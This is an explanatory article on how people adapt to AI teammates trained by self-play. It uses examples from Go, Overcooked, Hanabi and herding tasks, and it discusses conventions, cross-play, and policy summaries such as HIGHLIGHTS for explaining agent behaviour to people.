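# How People Adapt to AI Teammates Trained by Self-Play

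## Self-play, teamwork and the games used to study them

In self-play, a computer program learns a task by playing with or against copies of itself. The method is best known for producing chess, Go and poker programs stronger than any human player. It can also train a program to work with a partner, for instance as the second cook in a kitchen game. Because such a program has only played with copies of itself, it forms its habits without people, and a human teammate has to work out what it is doing during the game. Researchers study how much performance these mixed teams lose in the meantime, and who should adapt to whom.

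### Reward, policy and self-play

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Designers set the reward so that a higher total means the task went better. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is called its policy, and in most current systems a neural network computes it. Over millions of attempts, training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

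The reward can be very simple. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players drive simulated cattle into a pen. The agent lost 0.0001 points at every step, to discourage delay. It gained 0.6 points, divided by the number of animals, for each animal in the pen, and lost twice that amount for each one that escaped. The reward did not depend on how easy the agent was to follow.

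In self-play the agent controls all the players during training. Its partner or opponent therefore improves as its policy does, and the designers need no recordings of people. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it began with the rules and a network with random settings. Before each move, a search procedure ran 1,600 simulations of the rest of the game, using the network's predictions to choose which continuations to explore. The winner of each game received +1 and the loser −1. Training then adjusted the network so that its move choices came closer to those the search had picked, and its forecasts of the winner came closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle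 repeated. After about three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The same team trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and colleagues took this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's play was "qualitatively different" from people's. It also learned in an odd order, picking up ladders (long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early) late in its training.

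In a commentary that *Nature* printed beside Singh's *A big step for AI* (2017), Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association observed that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, but they called some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". The harsher word "alien" comes from reactions to games that an older AlphaGo played against itself. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Western player, complained in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) that it was hard to "attach a story" to the moves in those games. Versions before AlphaGo Zero had started from thousands of human games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017), so starting from human data did not keep the later play familiar.

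### Playing against people and playing with them

None of this strangeness cost AlphaGo Zero anything, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average score of player 1 when the two players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The optimal strategy for player 1 is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

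The inner minimum is the agent's score against the most damaging opponent possible. The agent gets at least that score against any other opponent, so it does not need a model of how people play.

In a shared-reward game both players receive the same score, and self-play looks for the pair of policies that does best together:

$$(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The calculation no longer includes a minimum. It now assumes that the partner carries out $\pi_2^*$ and gives no guarantee if the partner does something else.

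Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two examples to show how a human mistake can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive example, the agent chooses left or right and the human replies. A perfect opponent would hold the agent to 3 points on the right and fewer on the left, so the agent goes right. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, going left offers 8 points if the human picks the best reply. The agent goes left, but the human picks the other reply and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

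Zero-sum and shared-reward games also differ in how their equilibria combine. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and a game may have many. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in two-player zero-sum games they are interchangeable, so the players can choose policies from different equilibria and lose nothing. This fails when the players share a reward. On a road, for example, "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, but if one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right, they collide.

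The guarantee for competitive games holds for optimal play, which a trained program only approximates. Carroll and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis about why self-play agents that had never met a human did so well against human experts. Mixed teams of people and AI agents had also done well in the video game Dota and in Capture the Flag, which seems to show that self-play carries over to teamwork. Carroll and colleagues suggested that these teams' advantage may come from the agent's own skill and owe little to coordination. Researchers therefore looked for tasks in which a strong player cannot make up for weak teammates.

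### Conventions, strangers and best responses

A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners follow it. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but everybody has to pick the same side.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent controls both players, so it settles on one of the nine and scores the full point with its copy every time. Chance in training determines which of the nine it chooses, so two agents from separate training runs have a one-in-nine chance of matching and can expect about 0.11 points together. Two strangers who reasoned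 carefully would both pull the tenth lever, since it is the only one that stands out, and score 0.9. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever because an agent paired with its copy can score 1 by using any of the others.

Pairing agents that trained separately, as in this test, is called cross-play. It is like two couples who have each practised a dance at home swapping partners at a party. If $A$ and $B$ are two training runs, the self-play score is $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A)$ and the cross-play score is $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$. A large drop from the first to the second suggests that the agents rely on private conventions. A small drop does not establish that they will work well with people. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) warn that tests of AI agents against one another may measure how well they fit other AI agents rather than how well they fit people.

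Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without practising together first, as two strangers do when they approach each other in a narrow corridor and pass without bumping. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the term for partners that trained independently and cannot adapt to each other during the test. Hu and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring both partners to have prepared for meeting strangers and to share no background that would make one action more obvious than another. People do not fit this definition because they share background knowledge. Asked where to look for a friend lost in New York, they choose places that both of them know. They also use conventions of their own, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents built for the stricter definition avoid specialised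 conventions and fail with partners who rely on them.

A best response is the policy that scores highest given what the partner does. If a friend always turns up ten minutes late, the best response is to leave home ten minutes later. When self-play converges, each copy's policy is a best response to the other copy's, which is different from a best response to a person. Hu and colleagues observe that if designers could accurately predict what a person will do in every situation, they would only need to compute a best response to that prediction. A person who gradually learns to score better with a fixed-policy agent is likewise searching for a best response to the agent.

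### Overcooked

The most common kitchen task is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues built this version for an experiment in which self-play agents did much worse with a simulated human than with copies of themselves. Two cooks share a kitchen, seen from above. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every timestep, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Studies usually report the points earned in 400 timesteps, so a score of 100 means five soups.

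Everything depends on the floor plan, and the original study used five:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* places each cook better for a different job.
- *Coordination Ring* makes both cooks travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- *Forced Coordination* removes the collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across the counter, which is quicker than carrying them round and not obvious at first.

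In a typical failure, one soup is ready and a second pot still lacks an onion. The human stands near the plates, but the best joint plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to serve, because each is better placed for that task. The human reaches for a plate instead. An agent whose policy depends on an optimal partner keeps heading for its own plates, so both cooks go to serve the same soup and the second pot still lacks an onion.

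### Hanabi

In Overcooked, each player can see everything, and the difficulty is deciding who does what. Hanabi, a card game that Bard and colleagues proposed as a challenge for AI research, adds hidden information because players see each other's cards but not their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. With two players, each holds five cards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player does one of the following:

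- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match. This costs one token.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token, and the player draws a new card.
- *Play a card.* If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays on the table. If not, the card is lost and so is a life.

The game ends when the team completes the stacks or loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. A perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but many researchers count the cards it had played by then, so average scores from two papers are not always comparable.

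Hints are too scarce to describe every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while there are 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a number. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose no red card is on the table yet and your partner points out your only red card. The hint doesn't include the card's number, but your partner would have little reason to mention it unless it were the red 1, so you play it. Experienced players have built systems of conventions on such inferences. Fukushima and colleagues found that, in games between people on a public website, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal content of the hints.

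Agents that train together can develop codes that have no such reasoning behind them. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. The code works between copies of the agents, but a human partner would take the hint to be about red or yellow cards.

### Herding

The herding task tests how well partners coordinate their movements in real time. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews the original version, in which two people stand at a tabletop display and each moves a herder by hand. Targets wander at random and flee from any herder that comes close. The pair must keep all the targets inside a circle for a set share of the trial, for example 70% of one minute.

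Beginners usually start with "search and recover". They split the field in two, and each player chases whichever target on their own side has strayed furthest from the circle. This works well enough while the targets are few or slow. Some pairs discover a better method, "oscillatory containment", in which both herders sweep back and forth around the herd and form a moving fence. Nalepka and colleagues report that sweeping in step or in opposition makes no difference to the result. The players don't need to agree on this detail of their joint strategy, so herding is more forgiving than Hanabi in this respect.

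"Novice" and "expert" have particular meanings in this research. *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions during Skillful Joint-Action via Machine Learning* (2022) used a task with four targets on a large touch screen. Novices were new to the task, and a pair failed eight times on average before reaching four successes. The experts had completed more than 100 successful trials, but there were only three expert pairs, drawn from the researchers who had run the earlier experiments.

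A newer version puts one person and one agent on a walled field of 120 by 90 metres, which the person sees in first-person view. There are three to five targets, which stand still until a herder comes within 10 metres. The trial ends when all of them are at rest inside the zone. bin Kamruddin and colleagues gave all their agents the same human-like way of moving and used the policy only to choose the next target, so any difference between the agents comes from that choice. The self-play agents' choices and paths resembled those of human pairs the least.

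## Why self-play strategies surprise people and the agent does not adjust

When both partners use the same policy $p$, the self-play objective for a shared-reward game comes down to maximising

$$J(p, p)$$

No person appears in this expression, so a strategy that people would find natural has no advantage over one that they would not.

Self-play agents can surprise people for several reasons. Training may settle by chance on one of two conventions that score equally well. An action may carry a meaning that only a copy of the agent can understand. The agent may have found a stronger way to play than people have. Training also doesn't reward the agent for being easy to follow. A person only has to find out which arbitrary convention the agent uses, but may also need to know why a strong, unfamiliar move works.

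### Arbitrary choices among equal conventions

As in the lever game, $J(p,p)$ does not distinguish between policies that reach the same top score. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's random initial settings and the random actions it tries early in training. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows this with Tiny Hanabi, a much smaller version of the card game, where self-play can learn either of two conventions. Thirty training runs that differed only in their random starting points did not all settle on the same convention.

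Full Hanabi leaves far more room for such differences. Bard and colleagues compared agents that had trained separately and ended with similar scores. One used colour hints to signal that its partner could probably discard their fourth card. Another used the different colours to indicate which card its partner should play. In two-player games, the ten best agents of this type each averaged at least 20 points when paired with a copy of themselves. When they were paired with each other, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. The drop was steeper because a lost game counted as zero.

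Hu and colleagues trace much of the problem to symmetries, ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged. If you swap red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi, the rules and scores stay the same. A code that gives two of the five colours the same meaning therefore has at least ten equally good versions. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent to play with partners who may have picked a different version.

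The learning method also affects how arbitrary the resulting strategy is. Bard and colleagues trained a second type of agent, called Rainbow, which reached nearly the same strategy in every run. It mostly gave number hints, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suggest that Rainbow's very short memory left it with fewer possible strategies. A person would still have to learn this convention, but could then use it with any Rainbow agent.

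In Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, cooks can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction works if the partners agree. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents usually relied on one direction for a given part of the task. People had no fixed preference, so they often met the agent head-on, and the collisions continued until the person gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes an agent whose partner always brought it onions from the right during training. If a person brings them from the left, the agent may not respond properly, because it has never been in that situation.

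### Meanings that only a copy can read

The Hanabi agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean "your newest card is playable" come from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018). After one of these hints, the partner played its newest card next more than 80% of the time. The code is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and a single hint is enough to get it played. All of the highest-scoring agents examined in the paper used two colours this way.

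Such a hint is also literally true, so a person who takes it at face value has no sign that they have missed anything.

The same agents had other signals. When one hinted "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card over a quarter of the time. Sometimes an agent tried to play a card that did not fit on any stack, giving up one of the team's three lives to pass on information. This would look like a blunder to a human partner. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got roughly 40% of their information about the cards from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and counting cards.

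The original Overcooked gives agents little reason to invent signals, since both cooks see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) limits each cook's view to nearby squares and, in some layouts, shows the recipe to only one of them. Self-play agents began to signal the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with a partner from another training run, these agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup.

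### Strong play that people have not worked out

AlphaGo Zero won games with middle-game moves that puzzled experts. Such a move has a reason, but a partner who doesn't know the reason can't predict what comes next.

Cooperative games offer less evidence of this cause. Foerster and colleagues' agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25 in two-player Hanabi, the best result at the time, and the researchers admit that some of the agents' play is hard to follow. FireFlower, a hand-written program that uses human-style conventions, averaged 23.37 under the same rules. The extra 0.8 points may come from codes that pack more information into each move rather than from deeper insight into the game. Bard and colleagues note that experienced human teams are reputed to be stronger than the hand-written programs, so a strange move in Hanabi isn't necessarily better than a conventional one.

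Hanabi does have strong strategies that few people would guess. Bard and colleagues also tested HatBot, another hand-written program, which borrows a trick from logic puzzles about coloured hats. It chooses a recommended action for every other player, converts the recommendations to numbers, adds them up and signals the total through its choice of hint. Each partner can see everyone else's cards, so each can work out the other recommendations and subtract them to find their own. HatBot averaged 22.56 points in five-player games, compared with 16.80 for the best learned agent. Bard and colleagues think people could learn this system, although it isn't intuitive.

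Strong play can also fail because it needs an equally strong partner. For two of the Overcooked layouts, Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that computed a nearly perfect plan for both cooks. It did very well when paired with itself and far worse with a simulated human. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, since the plan relied on a partner who always took the fastest path, and people move much more slowly.

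### No reward for being understood

In some of the OvercookedV2 layouts, the cook who can see the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other. Any partner can understand this signal, but the team loses points each time the button is pressed. Placing an ingredient on the counter as a code for the recipe loses no points and works just as well with a copy, so self-play favours the private code. In the simpler of these layouts, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 with partners from other training runs. Scores can be negative because a team may lose points for a wrong delivery.

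Here the reward penalised the one signal a stranger could have understood, and a designer who looked only at the self-play score would have seen an improvement.

### The burden of adaptation

A person who joins such an agent begins with some way of playing and changes it from round to round. Let $h_t$ be the person's policy in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, the burden of adaptation in points is

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(p,p) - J(p,h_t) \right]$$

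Each term is the score two copies of the agent would have earned together minus the score the person and the agent earned together. It does not include the person's additional time and effort.

Suppose a kitchen task involves three choices that nobody talks about: which way to walk round, which pot to fill first and who serves the soup. Each has two options, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ conventions, and the agent's training has fixed one of them. A round earns 10 points if the person matches the agent on all three choices, and 0 otherwise. Every failed round therefore adds 10 points to the burden. The total depends on what the person can find out:

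- *The person learns only that the round failed.* They try the conventions one by one without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the number of failures is anywhere from 0 to 7. The average is $(0 + 1 + \dots + 7)/8 = 3.5$ failed rounds, or 35 points.
- *The person can see each mismatch.* One failed round shows which choices were wrong, and each has only one alternative, so the second round succeeds. The first guess is wrong with probability 7/8. The expected loss is 0.875 rounds, or 8.75 points.
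- *Somebody tells the person the convention beforehand.* They lose nothing.

The difference widens quickly as the task grows. With six choices there are 64 conventions, and a person using blind trial and error fails 31.5 rounds on average. A person who can see the mismatches still loses slightly less than one round on average.

In real games, a partial match usually earns something, and the person may never be as fast as a copy. In that case the terms never reach zero, and $B$ keeps growing even after the person has learned all they can. To measure only the points lost while the person learns, one would replace $J(p,p)$ with the best score this person could reach with this agent. The copies' score also isn't always the highest possible. In one version of the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent and a simulated human outscored two copies of the agent, probably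 because self-play had not trained the agent well in one of the two roles.

### Why the person does the adapting

In the formula, $p$ stays fixed while $h_t$ changes from round to round. Designers normally stop training an agent before they release it, so its network then computes the same function from observations to actions in every game. Carroll and colleagues assumed a fixed agent like this but suggested adapting it during play as future work.

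Continuing to train these agents with a human partner would take far too long using the methods that produced them. Carroll and colleagues trained some of their Overcooked agents for 5 to 11 million timesteps, depending on the layout, which is 12,500 to 27,500 games of 400 timesteps each. The people in their study played each layout once. Hanabi agents need even more training. Bard and colleagues capped the "sample limited" version of their challenge at 100 million turns, or over a million games, and Foerster and colleagues' best agent took 16.3 billion learning steps.

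A frozen policy can still react to its partner. If a person fills a pot, the agent sees that it is full and moves on to another job. Some networks also have a memory, so their next action can depend on the whole game so far. A policy with a memory could in principle infer a partner's convention from a few turns of play and switch to it without any change to its network.

Self-play gives an agent no practice at adjusting to a new partner. Its partner is always a copy that follows the same convention, so recognising a different strategy never earns a reward. The Hanabi agents that did badly with unfamiliar partners in Bard and colleagues' test had a memory, but it had only recorded games with partners that shared their conventions.

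An agent can react constantly and still not learn about its partner. Carroll and colleagues' planner recalculated the whole joint plan from the new situation after every move, but each new plan still depended on the partner moving perfectly from then on, however slowly the partner had moved so far.

Strangers can do some tasks together only if they adjust to each other during the game. In two OvercookedV2 layouts, only one cook sees the recipe, there is no button, and the cooks find out whether a soup was right only after delivering it. Two strangers have to build a code from these results as they play. Gessler and colleagues tried four training methods, including self-play and Other-Play. Average scores with partners from other training runs ranged from −81 to 23, while self-play agents scored 145 and 194 with copies of themselves.

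### The founding experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent would work better with people if it had trained with a model of them, even a crude one. They recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They randomly split these games into two sets and trained a human model on each.

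The researchers trained the clones by behaviour cloning, which teaches a network to predict what a person would do in a given situation. The network received 64 facts about the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion and the state of the pots, and produced a probability for each action. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. Paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in three layouts, but well below that in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

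One clone served as a training partner. The other stood in for a real person in the tests. Carroll and colleagues compared these agents:

- *Self-play agents* trained only with copies of themselves.
- *Population-trained agents* came from groups of three that trained with one another. At intervals, an altered copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- *The human-aware agent* used the same learning method as the self-play agent, but its partner was the first clone. If it trained with the clone from the start, it tended to let the clone do the work, so in most layouts it began with self-play and switched over gradually.
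- *The first clone itself* played as an agent, to test whether imitating people is enough.
- *A "gold standard" agent* trained with the second clone, the one used in the test, and so had the best possible preparation.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even the clone. The human-aware agent did better than all of these and came closer to the gold standard. Part of the self-play agents' drop came from having a weaker partner, since even the gold standard scored less with the simulated human than the self-play agents scored with their copies. The self-play agents could have avoided the rest of the drop, because the gold standard scored well above them with the same partner.

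Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planners in two layouts. A planner that knew exactly how the simulated human would act did much better than the one that assumed a perfect partner. But when it planned around the first clone and then played with the second, its model of the partner was slightly wrong, and it often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward. The human-aware learning agent coped with the same error.

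In the next study, 60 people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$ against self-play and $p < 0.01$ against population training) but smaller than in the simulation.

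The result also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many the participants seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). The user study also used earlier versions of the agents than the published simulation did.

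Carroll and colleagues suspect the effect shrank because real people, unlike the clone, adapt. In Cramped Room, an agent carrying soup always went right and then down to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way and another short route was open. People learned to keep the corner clear. Such learning helps self-play agents most, since they have the most habits for people to discover. If this is right, tests with simulated partners that never learn will underestimate how well self-play agents do with people. The explanation is still a guess, because the study did not measure how scores changed as people gained experience.

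The human-aware agent's policy was also frozen, but in Coordination Ring the agent tended to adapt its route to the person's when it was carrying onions. When it was bringing a plate to the pot, it stuck to the shorter path. It could adapt because its training partner had used both routes.

### Failures with no strategy behind them

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the benefit of training with a clone came mostly from variety and had little to do with people. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely because population training was supposed to provide variety and had not helped, and because planners, which can handle any situation, showed the same pattern. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

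Gessler and colleagues tested this idea with AI partners. For each of the original layouts, they trained ten agents separately, let them play with one another and saved every tenth situation that came up. The agents then continued self-play from these situations. They never trained with agents from other runs, so they could not develop conventions together. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. The other two layouts had hardly any gap to begin with.

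They conclude that agents fail with strangers in the original Overcooked mainly because they end up in unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, more than half the gap remained, so conflicting conventions about the direction of travel may also be a cause. The study included no people, who may differ from a self-play agent in ways that another self-play agent does not.

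Gessler and colleagues also describe people playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. If a player left plates on several counters, an agent might stand still in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although it could still have made soup. A human teammate might mistake this for a strategy and try to interpret it. In terms of the worked example, the person would be trying to work out which of the eight conventions the agent was following, when it was not following any.

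### Locating individual conventions inside a policy

A low cross-play score shows that two partners coordinate poorly, but it doesn't identify which convention is responsible. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for individual conventions in Hanabi. They used the "convention gap", a measure from Fukushima and colleagues of how much less often plays fail than expected from the literal content of the hints. They sorted the plays by situation to see where the gap was largest.

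The agents came in five levels and learned through a method called Off-Belief Learning instead of ordinary self-play. Level 1 learned to take hints literally, and each later level learned to interpret its partner's actions as if the level below had chosen them. Ordinary self-play may produce other conventions, but this series is useful because it shows a convention developing step by step.

One habit accounted for about three quarters of level 5's gap: playing a card immediately after the partner had hinted its colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the number, so based on the literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. At level 1, such plays failed about as often as the literal information predicted. The level 5 partners had in effect adopted the rule that a colour hint means "play this card". A person who learned this one rule would understand most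 of what level 5 conveys beyond the literal hints, whereas the worked example treated all three choices as equally important.

Experienced players would not have to learn it. Fukushima and Puphal analysed 425 games between people on a public website and found a gap of 40.9 percentage points in this situation, almost the same as the 40.3 for level 5.

The clearest difference was the "finesse", a convention that people had and the agents lacked. In a finesse, a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play another card, which no hint has touched. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, the 193 plays that fit this pattern had a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 almost never played this way. A person who tried a finesse with this agent would probably get no response, so people's conventions can mislead an agent as well. The players belonged to a community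 that publishes and teaches its conventions, and a casual player would share fewer of them.

Fukushima and Puphal then blocked particular plays to see how much the agents depended on them. When they stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, its average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. When they prohibited it from ever playing a card that only colour hints had touched, the score fell by 5.77 points. They also blocked plays in eight narrower situations. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The agents could evidently pass on the same information in several ways, so a designer who wanted to make such a policy easier to follow would achieve little by banning a single odd habit.

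They also paired agents from different levels, which shows what a frozen policy does when its partner doesn't share its convention. Level 1's colour hints do not reliably mean "play this card", but level 5 still played cards after them, and its failure rate in this situation rose from about 1% to 13.3%. The pair averaged 19.33 points a game, less than two copies of level 1 (21.09) and about 4.8 points less than two copies of level 5 (24.16). Neither policy could change, so playing more games together would not reduce the average loss.

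## The view that people can learn the strategy from well-chosen examples

A person could probably learn the level 5 Hanabi agent's main rule, that a colour hint means "play this card", from a few clips of the agent playing. Several research groups take this approach, leaving an agent's policy unchanged and looking for the best examples of it to show people.

### The case for showing examples

A strange strategy may be stronger than a familiar one. HatBot's system, for example, is hard to guess but easily outscored the learned agents in five-player Hanabi. Retraining an agent to play more like a human might remove such an advantage. This argument is weaker for arbitrary conventions, since a designer loses nothing by replacing "clockwise" with "anticlockwise".

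A single example can also be enough to reveal the agent's convention. In the kitchen task with eight possible conventions, one clip of two copies of the agent completing a round shows which one it follows, so the person can match it from the first round.

Finding good examples can take far fewer games than training an agent. Carroll and colleagues needed more than 10,000 games to train an Overcooked agent. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) ran only 50 simulated games to choose clips of an agent playing a version of Pac-Man. Each summary had five clips of 40 states each, the equivalent of half a game of Overcooked.

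Clips are worth watching only if they help enough to justify the time. A person who can see each mismatch learns quickly anyway, so clips would save them little time. Clips help more when a failed round gives no clue about what went wrong, or when even one failure is dangerous, as with a self-driving car.

### Finding the moments when the choice of action matters

A policy summary is a small set of situations, chosen to show how an agent behaves overall. People who watch the agent from the beginning might sit through long stretches in which nothing happens. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects moments when a wrong action would greatly worsen the agent's outcome.

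It relies on action values. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A turn in a city has low importance if taking the next one would be just as quick, but a motorway exit has high importance because missing it causes a long delay.

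The table applies the formula to four situations in Pac-Man, with invented values. The player earns points by eating pellets and must avoid the ghosts. A power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time.

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A ghost is one square to the left | Right: 900 | Left: 150 | 750 |
| B. A ghost is one square above | Down: 880 | Up: 180 | 700 |
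| C. A power pellet is one square to the right | Right: 1,300 | Left: 850 | 450 |
| D. The corridor is empty and the ghosts are far away | Left: 620 | Right: 600 | 20 |

Suppose the summary has room for two clips and the agent meets these situations in the order A, C, B, D. HIGHLIGHTS starts with A and C. B then replaces C, because B's importance is 700 and C's is 450. D scores too low to replace either clip. The viewer sees A and B, which both show the agent running away from a ghost.

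A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. B resembles A and is less important, so it stays out, and the viewer sees an escape and a power pellet. The order still matters, because if A and B had come first, C would have scored lower than either and stayed out.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the same formula to Pac-Man. The most important states were again those right beside food or close to a ghost, and the researchers pointed out that these are not necessarily the states a player should aim for. A clip of such a moment may leave out the longer plan that led to it. HIGHLIGHTS partly compensates by including the states leading up to each chosen state and the ten states after it.

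### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries helped people judge how good an agent was. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. These agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. The participants also chose between agents using clips picked at random and clips from the start of each agent's play.

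People's odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with the random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In another experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

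People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident in their choice. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may not realise how much a short summary leaves out.

A person can pick the better of two agents without being able to predict what either will do next. Amir and Amir did not ask people to predict the agents' actions or to play with them, but listed both as measures for later work.

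Later researchers questioned whether the moments with the largest gaps represent an agent fairly. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that they show an agent at its best, and that people also need to see its limitations. However, the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest Pac-Man agent included a clip of a ghost catching it, and viewers cited that clip when they explained their choices. *I Don't Think So* (2021) argues that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, which makes their summaries look the same. It proposes showing situations in which the agents disagree. HIGHLIGHTS remains a common point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

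### Summaries for people who may have to take over

A person who supervises an agent mainly needs to know where it fails. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied a supervisor who can take control for a fixed number of steps but incurs a penalty for doing so. The supervisor has to step in often enough to prevent avoidable mistakes, but not so often that the agent is of little use.

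Menkes and colleagues proposed three ways to score a summary and tested one of them with people. A program studies only the clips in summary $S$ and learns to predict the agent's actions. It then makes predictions for a set $D$ of states it has not seen:

$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log P_S(a \mid s)$$

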